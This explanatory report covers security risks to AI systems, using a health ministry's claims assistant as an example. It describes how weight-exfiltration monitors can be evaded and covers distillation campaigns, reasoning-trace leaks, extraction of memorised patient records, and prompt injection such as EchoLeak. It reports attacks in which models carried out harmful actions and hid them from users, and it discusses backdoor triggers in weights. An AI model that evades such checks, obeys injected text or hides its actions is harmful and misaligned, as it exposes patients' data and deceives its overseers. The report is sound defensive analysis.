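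Honest servers can also produce different tokens from one run to the next, because graphics processors do not always round numbers the same way. The checker therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. A thief can still send data through the choice among acceptable tokens, but a choice among *n* tokens can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. One acceptable token carries no information, two can carry one bit, and four can carry two. Adding up these amounts across a response gives the most that a thief could send without using a token that the checker would reject.

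For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model in the study, checking cut this maximum to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the responses, while wrongly flagging under 1 per cent of legitimate tokens. In one example, a thief who could have copied a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. Rinberg and colleagues note that the model may have lost its value by then. But their example assumes that the thief cannot compress the weights, and sevenfold compression would reduce 200 days to about 29.

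Checking responses takes a modest amount of computing power. The trusted server already has the finished response, so it can check all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. It also needs to check only a random sample. If a thief has altered 1 per cent of responses, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these.

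Protecting the checking system may take more resources than running it. The developer needs a second server that the intruder cannot reach, complete records that nobody can alter, a secret way of choosing the sample, and random numbers that the intruder cannot control. If any of these fails, the intruder might be able to avoid the checks.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an investigation. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one token that did not match. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, it did so for nearly every honest series of 250 responses and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know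 the seed.

Their own method keeps a running score across responses. The score rises when a response contains mismatches that rounding seldom causes and falls otherwise, and an alarm goes off when it reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and serving software match those the developer used to set up the test.

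On four models, the method caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and gave no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch, because they could make their changes look more like rounding errors. The method caught all of those sending about 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but within 250 responses it caught none of those sending about 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

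At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder would need more than 260 trillion tokens to send an uncompressed terabyte. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 of the longest responses in the test. Checking responses can therefore make stealing a large model very slow while doing little to protect a password or key.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not cover someone who carries the weights out of the building. A terabyte fits on a single portable drive, so an employee with access to the storage could bypass every network limit.

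It also leaves out copies held elsewhere, such as backups, which the limits on the main service do not cover. Rinberg and colleagues warn that even an encrypted backup may be at risk, because a thief who has copied it needs only the key from the main system. That key is small enough to get past almost any limit on outgoing traffic, so the developer should keep it away from the servers that answer customers.

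Finally, an intruder may not need to copy the weights. Someone who controls the server could run the model there, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and send out only the answers. The small amount of outgoing text may look like normal use, and the intruder can keep using the model and the developer's expensive hardware until the developer locks them out.

The size of the weights does little to protect the ministry's patient records, because each record is small. An intruder who could send out 1 gigabyte a day unnoticed would need almost three years to steal the one-terabyte model without compression. At the same rate, the intruder could take the notes on 100,000 claims a day, assuming 10 kilobytes per claim.

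## Can a model be copied through its public interface?

An outsider can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, requires no access to the developer's servers, and it is little affected by the limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of weights. A billion tokens of English text take up about 4 gigabytes, compared with a terabyte for the weights in the earlier example, and they leave the data centre as ordinary responses to customers.

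### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. To pass on a skill such as programming, an engineer collects the teacher's responses to a large set of programming tasks and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the remaining responses more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

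loss = −Σ log *p*(teacher's token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher chose. A token the student already gave a 90 per cent probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 1 per cent adds about 4.6. The student therefore learns most where it would have written something different.

A developer distilling its own model has better training data than a customer trying to copy it. Suppose the next word in an answer about a medical claim could be "approve", "query" or "refuse", and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A customer usually sees only the word the teacher outputs, but the developer can train the student on all three probabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry group of AI developers, lists the benefits of authorised distillation: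 the smaller model is cheaper and faster, and may run on a customer's own device. Leading developers routinely make smaller versions of their models this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude to grade responses against a marking scheme. A student model can use such grades to learn by trial and error.

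Safeguards may not carry over to a student model, because it learns mainly from what its examples show. A set of programming answers contains few refusals to help with a weapon, so a student model trained on it can learn to program without learning to refuse such requests. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI raised this risk in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

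An experiment with a Chinese teacher model suggests the same. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which censored its answers far more on questions sensitive to China than on comparable ones. The students improved at financial reasoning and did not become more censored. Yu and colleagues work for a company that promotes models of this kind. Political censorship also differs from a safeguard against weapons, though a narrow set of training examples would leave out both.

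### What the companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

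Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that month, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries.

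In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale campaigns against US models. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP.

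On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued joint advisory AA26-251A, which no allied agency signed. The three US agencies name six Chinese companies and put the total at billions of tokens across millions of requests since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period given by the agencies | US models allegedly used | Claude exchanges in Anthropic's February and June disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
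| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude models including Fable 5; GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Over 28.8 million, in April to June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Not covered |
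| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Not covered |

The agencies also say the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, using cloud providers and other intermediaries, and going through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The companies' software switched to another route automatically if a US company blocked one.

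The Chinese government's role is much less certain. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. Even if the government knew about the campaigns, it may not have ordered them.

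The agencies also infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the number of requests shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers but not how much those answers contributed to its finished model.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to train on that model's answers.

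These problems do not invalidate the main accusation, which Anthropic also made against four of the six companies. But the two accounts are not fully independent, because the agencies rely partly on industry disclosures. SCSP cautions that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the company's counts.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day, saying it had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Neither that article nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply from any of the six companies. SCSP mentions a denial by Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about chip supply.

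### Checking accounts and limiting requests

Developers can check customers' identities before giving them access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. Such checks make a campaign harder, but distillers can get around them by having someone else pass the checks for them. ASIS International cites an April 2026 congressional report that found Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after US companies tightened their controls.

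A distiller may not even need an intermediary's account. It could instead buy conversations that other people have already had with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to block. The developer sees only a customer using the service normally.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, have a similar weakness. The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. Moonshot spread 3.4 million exchanges over hundreds of accounts, or several thousand each, so a strict limit would have hindered it more. Low limits force a distiller to open more accounts, which gives the developer more chances to notice shared payment methods or synchronised requests.

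A developer has to compare activity across accounts to find those links, but if a distiller uses several providers, each may see only part of the activity. The agencies therefore want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other developers and the authorities. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who should organise wider sharing among competitors, or what legal protection the participants would have.

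### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning trace is valuable training material because it includes the method, with its abandoned attempts and corrections, as well as the result. Developers usually hide the full trace and show customers at most a summary.

Reasoning traces have proved difficult to keep hidden. In August 2026, *Stolen Thoughts* showed that a weaker model could reveal the encrypted reasoning of a stronger one from the same company, a problem that affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI blocked that route, but the security company Xint then found another, which Becker (2026) disclosed in October in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*. The new route used compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item. A user could pass an item containing one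 model's reasoning to an older model, which output the reasoning in readable form.

*OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Becker said the flaw had allowed large-scale distillation of leading models. Xint had shown that reasoning traces could leak but did not report training a model on them, so it is unclear how much they would have helped with distillation.

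OpenAI has since reported much stronger protection. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). An attacker using the tested methods would need about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same number of traces, and would be much easier to notice. The figure does not cover undiscovered methods, which included the compaction flaw until August.

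Even if a model's reasoning were kept perfectly secret, a distiller would still have a lot to learn from its actions. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models on a teacher model's actions without its reasoning, then tested them on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps.

| Student | Training material | AppWorld success before | AppWorld success after |
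|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | The same actions, with short summaries of the reasoning | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 48% |

Adding the summaries roughly doubled the small student's success rate, so a developer that hides the full trace but shows a summary still gives away useful material. In the last case, the student's score also rose from 3 to 28 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The student still failed most tasks on both tests, and a company near the frontier might gain less than this weak student did.

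Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) instead trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from questions, answers and optional summaries. The reconstructed traces also improved student models considerably. However, OpenAI found in tests on coding and defensive security that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. Hiding the exact traces therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

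O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning tokens because customers pay for them and need them to see when an agent is going wrong. If the ministry's assistant began to misread a type of claim, its engineers might find the fault sooner with the full reasoning than with a short summary.

### When an honest customer looks like a distiller

Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a narrow skill. The ministry's assistant would produce the same pattern, because hundreds of clerks ask it about refused claims all day. Every adversarial distillation method the Frontier Model Forum describes also has harmless uses, such as having a model grade answers or explain its reasoning.

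Distillers are also rare among a large service's customers, so even a good detector may flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest accounts, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would lower that share to about three in ten.

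The harm depends on how the developer responds. If it closes the ministry's account, the clerks lose the service, but they know about it and can appeal. The agencies recommend a less visible response to suspected distillation, which is to alter the answers so that they are less useful for training. The altered answers might have shallower reasoning, reach the answer by a different correct route or vary in style. The developer would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account.

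A different style would hardly matter to the ministry, but shallower reasoning could lead a clerk to refuse a valid claim. The ministry might never find out why the assistant had become worse. The agencies report that distillers already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so silent degradation could fool careful attackers less often than ordinary customers.

Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities may also send thousands of difficult prompts and ask for step-by-step reasoning. If the developer secretly weakens the answers, the model will seem less capable than it is. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but developers can't notify evaluators who use anonymous accounts to see what the public gets.

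A developer could avoid much of this for large customers by verifying them in advance and promising in the contract not to degrade their answers without notice. Small customers and independent researchers have less bargaining power to get such terms.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

The argument for calling distillation theft is that developers spend heavily on abilities that a follower can then acquire for much less. This argument is strongest for hidden reasoning, which the developer has tried to keep secret and the distiller must get around a security control to obtain. It is weaker for visible answers, because the developer sold them, still has its model and may have no copyright in machine-written text.

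Breach of contract is easier to establish. Developers' terms commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers, and the agencies say the six companies' methods of access violated such terms. Opening accounts under false identities is also deceptive, whatever the customer does with the answers. SCSP treats authorisation as the key distinction. But a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides behind a reseller, which helps explain why Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published a proposal for sanctions and trade restrictions.

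China's Ministry of Commerce defends the technique itself, which the agencies also accept as legitimate, but its defence does not address the charge of fraudulent access. US developers also have difficulty claiming a right to control what others learn from their models' text because, as CyberScoop notes, artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

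### How much of a follower's progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic says the rapid advances of these Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with them and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The claim may still be right, but the public evidence is not enough to separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own engineering.

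The timing is mixed evidence that distillation helped Chinese models catch up. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate readings, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up came before the main period that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during it. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown further without the later campaigns. In a more recent comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

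Some of the gains from distillation may not require a stronger teacher. In the finance experiment, Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one trained on the outputs of the more advanced Chinese model. The experiment tested only one narrow skill, but it shows why not all improvement after distillation can be counted as knowledge taken from the teacher.

Followers also need computing power to train on whatever they collect. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company first tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the leading models. Uren thinks export controls on chips are more effective than the information sharing and diplomatic protests that the White House promised in April.

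## How does sensitive data leak from a model in use?

Patient records can leak from an AI assistant even if nobody steals or copies the model. When prompted, the model may repeat records it memorised during training. The assistant may search files that its user has no right to see. An outsider may also plant instructions in a document that cause the assistant to send data out when it reads them. Each route needs its own protection.

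### Records that a model has memorised

Training raises the probability that a model will output the text it was trained on, and some passages become so probable that the model can reproduce them. In an extraction attack, the attacker prompts the model until it outputs such a passage. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. This fact alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients at its HIV clinic, anyone whose record was in the training data has probably been a patient there.

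A model can also complete a sentence it has never seen because the sentence is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. It produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8 per cent of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses. When the test required the next 50 tokens instead of ten, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

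Medical notes carry a greater risk than Wikipedia because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, and models memorise repeated text more readily. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on three passes through 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 American patients. They then tested what attackers could learn about a patient from different amounts of starting information. For comparison, they ran the same tests on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

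An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, job and marital status, learned almost nothing. But when given the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), the model repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of the patient's notes in 95.9 per cent of its outputs. Those outputs drew on nearly three different notes on average.

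Ronaghi and colleagues measured how much the model leaked diagnoses by how reliably its outputs separated patients who had a condition from those who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Given the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The scores were 0.29 and 0.32 lower for patients outside the training data, so age and sex alone do not explain the model's results.

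Some of these figures overstate the danger. About 36 per cent of the memorised tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The diagnosis scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition, which for abortion and HIV were about a third of the total. About half of the test patients had the condition. When the model disclosed an abortion, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but only 7.7 per cent of patients in the full training data had one on record. With the same error rates, about 80 per cent of abortion disclosures would be right across the full training data, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

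Ronaghi and colleagues tested a model without the later training that teaches commercial models to refuse some requests. That training reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models. Most attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two books after the researchers got around its safeguards. Further medical training does not reliably erase memorised text either. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that up to 87 per cent of it survived. In a separate test, models they trained on 10,000 inpatient records reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information.

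Membership inference has been less successful against large models. In a strong attack, researchers train many "reference" models, some with a particular record and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 of them. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, their attack scored below 0.7 when the target was trained on its data only once, as is common for large models. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the training data and trained on it twice.

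An organisation that adapts a model to a small set of its own records often trains it on each record several times, so those records may be more exposed than the model's original training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a model that resists one may still be vulnerable to the other.

The simplest protection is to keep patient records out of the training data and let the model look them up when it needs them, as the health ministry's assistant does.

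### Differential privacy

Some organisations do need to train on sensitive records. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the resulting model:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ by one record, *M* is the training process, and *S* is any set of models that the process might produce. Adding or removing one patient's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

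Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a record was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, ε limits how confident the attacker can become after studying the model.

| ε | Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

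Engineers can limit how far each record moves the weights in a training step, then add random noise to hide the record's effect. The noise also hides some of the patterns the model is supposed to learn, so the model becomes less accurate.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. Google set ε to at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and judged the model about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. That is a large loss of usefulness for a general assistant, but it may be acceptable for a narrow task such as sorting claims.

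The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. The patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each. If ε is 2 for each note, it can reach 28 for a patient with 14 notes. Because e^28 is more than a trillion, that patient has practically no guarantee. Engineers can instead treat all of a patient's notes as one record, but this usually requires more noise or more patients.

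Some developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model. *VaultGemma* warns that calling the result "private" can mislead people, because the original training data is still unprotected. This is less of a problem if the original data was public and only the adaptation data was sensitive.

Training a model with differential privacy doesn't protect the information in its prompts. If the ministry's assistant retrieves a claim and shows it to the wrong clerk, the claim has leaked regardless of how the developer trained the model.

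### Searches that ignore the user's permissions

An assistant that looks up records can leak them without having memorised any. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Suppose a clerk in Sydney who handles claims from Tasmania asks about refused claims for anxiety treatment. If the assistant searches with a credential that can read every claim in Australia, the answer may describe the psychiatric care of the clerk's neighbour.

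If the ministry told the model to reveal only claims from Tasmania, the other claims would still be in the prompt, and the model would have to decide correctly every time what to reveal, even if a clerk kept rephrasing the question. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a filter that used a language model to enforce permissions, and the filter was right 85 per cent of the time on invented job roles. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would include 1,500 mistakes, some exposing forbidden claims and others hiding claims the clerk needed.

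It is much safer for the database to check permissions itself. The assistant passes on the clerk's identity with each search, and the database returns only the claims that this clerk may read, however the clerk words the question. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that such checks should cover everyone in a shared conversation. If the clerk brings in a colleague from another team, the assistant should retrieve only what both may see.

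*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to apply permissions to a document search.

| Method | How the ministry might use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by labels during the search | Label each claim with its region and team, and search only those the clerk may see | A change of policy may require new labels on many claims |
| Separate stores | Keep psychiatric claims in their own store, which only some staff can search | Duplicate data and more work to combine results |
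| Filtering after the search | Search everything, then remove forbidden claims before the model sees them | If the filter fails, nothing else protects the claims |

Filtering after the search is the easiest method to build and the weakest. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test in which this method fetched unauthorised material for 86.1 per cent of queries. The filter might still have removed that material before a user saw it, but privacy in those cases would depend on the filter alone.

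Checks in the database depend on accurate labels. If someone enters the wrong region for a claim, the database will apply its rule using that region. The checks can also make an assistant slower or less useful. For example, the clerk in Tasmania might miss a Sydney decision that explains how to handle a similar claim. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds this trade-off common among protections for retrieval.

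### Instructions hidden in documents

Even when the permissions are correct, an assistant may leak data because of instructions planted in the text it reads. A clinic's notes come from outside the ministry, and someone could add text telling the assistant to find other patients' records and send them elsewhere. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives its instructions, the clerk's question and the clinic's notes as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

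EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put confidential data into a web address in its reply. The employee's software would then contact that address without the employee clicking on anything, sending the data to the attacker.

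Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. The flaw became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The case shows that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not how often criminals use such methods.

The attack got past Copilot's filter for hostile instructions and its restrictions on links and outside images. Each restriction covered only some ways of sending data out. In the last step, a Microsoft service on the approved list forwarded the request to an outside address.

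### How well defences stand up to persistent attackers

Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the text until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences tried to make the user's real task clearer to the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95 per cent of the time.

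Newer models resist individual attempts much better. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a real outsider would probably find it harder.

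An attack that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Extra safeguards reduced the chance over 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so what an agent can do may matter as much as which model it uses.

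OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. At the new rate, about two in every 1,000 hostile documents would still succeed on average. OpenAI used an automated attacker from the same programme in both training and testing, so the model may do worse against people who use different methods.

Checks outside the model can be more reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an attacker that learned from its failures. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the test used secrets planted in advance, which software can recognise more easily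 than a patient's diagnosis reworded in everyday language.

### Keeping untrusted text, private data and outgoing channels apart

The safest response is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. Prompt injection gives an attacker a direct way to steal data only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out.

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with labels and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. The labels work only if the model obeys, and one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated used similar markers. A stricter design uses two agents with different access. One reads incoming documents but cannot search the ministry's claims or contact anyone. It passes a few fixed fields, such as a date, a treatment code and an amount, to ordinary software, which rejects anything in the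 wrong format. The other agent can search claims but sees only those fields from the documents.

This design protects the data's confidentiality better than its accuracy. It loses the explanations and context in the original document, and a hostile note could still make the first agent report a false amount, so a clerk should check important fields against the document.

The hardest problem for the ministry's assistant is that a clinic's note is both private and untrusted. A clerk who asks why the ministry refused a claim may need the assistant to read the whole note, so the ministry cannot keep private data apart from untrusted text without making the assistant much less useful. The ministry can instead remove the channels through which the assistant could send data out. The assistant would show the clerk plain text, without working links or outside images, and would have no access to email.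 The clerk would have to write to the clinic separately, which takes longer.

The ministry could also limit each conversation to one claim. A hostile note could then distort the answer about the patient in that claim, but could not make the assistant collect other patients' records. If the clerk needs to compare several claims, the ministry could allow a wider search that returns only codes and amounts.

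If an agent has to send messages to be useful, ordinary software can show an employee the exact text and recipient of each message and hold it until the employee approves it. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because the winning attacks in the Gray Swan competition often made the model hide what it had done. Approval becomes less useful when employees have hundreds of messages to check and start accepting them without reading.

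### What the provider keeps

Sensitive data can also leak from copies that the model's provider keeps. The provider may store the clerks' prompts, including the claims in them, to fix faults, investigate misuse or improve its models. OpenAI runs automated monitoring on all customer sessions in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, to detect harmful actions by the model. This monitoring can protect a customer from its own agent, but another system then processes the customer's data.

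The longer the provider stores prompts, the more a thief could take at once. If clerks send 5,000 prompts a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, a breach could expose 150,000 prompts. Deleting them after one day would cut that to about 5,000. However, if the ministry discovered an attack two weeks later, the provider would no longer have the prompts that might show how it happened. The ministry could keep its own copy in Australia for investigators, but it would then have to protect it.

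The contract should state whether deletion covers backups and flagged conversations, and whether the provider may train on any of the data. It should also specify which employees can read prompts and why, and require the provider to record each time they do. Even then, a court order may force the provider to keep data longer than the contract allows.

The ministry can verify only some of this. It can check its own records to see what it sent, and an independent auditor can inspect the provider's settings and access records. Confidential computing can show which software received the prompts, but it doesn't prove what happened to any copies the software passed on. No outside test can prove that a provider has deleted every copy.

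The ministry has more control over what it sends. Its software could replace names and claim numbers with temporary codes before a prompt leaves Australia, then restore them in the answer. This would make stolen prompts less useful with little effect on the answers, since the model rarely needs a patient's name to explain a refused claim. But Ronaghi and colleagues warn that details such as a patient's job, location and medical history can still identify someone, so the ministry would also need to leave out any parts of the notes that the question doesn't require.

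## How can training data, software and suppliers be tampered with?

An attacker who cannot break into an AI developer's systems may still be able to tamper with something the developer gets from outside. Training text comes from millions of websites, much of the software comes from open-source projects, and contractors label examples or analyse how customers use the service. The health ministry can limit what its assistant searches and sends out but cannot control what someone did to the model before the ministry signed the contract.

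### Hidden triggers

Testing is likely to reveal poisoned data that makes a model worse at everything, but a backdoor is much harder to find. The attacker plants training examples in which some unwanted behaviour always follows a particular phrase, the trigger. The model learns this link and behaves normally until the trigger appears. A claims model with a backdoor could handle thousands of test claims correctly, then approve any claim whose notes contain one odd phrase. Unlike a prompt injection, a backdoor is already in the weights when the ministry starts using the model.

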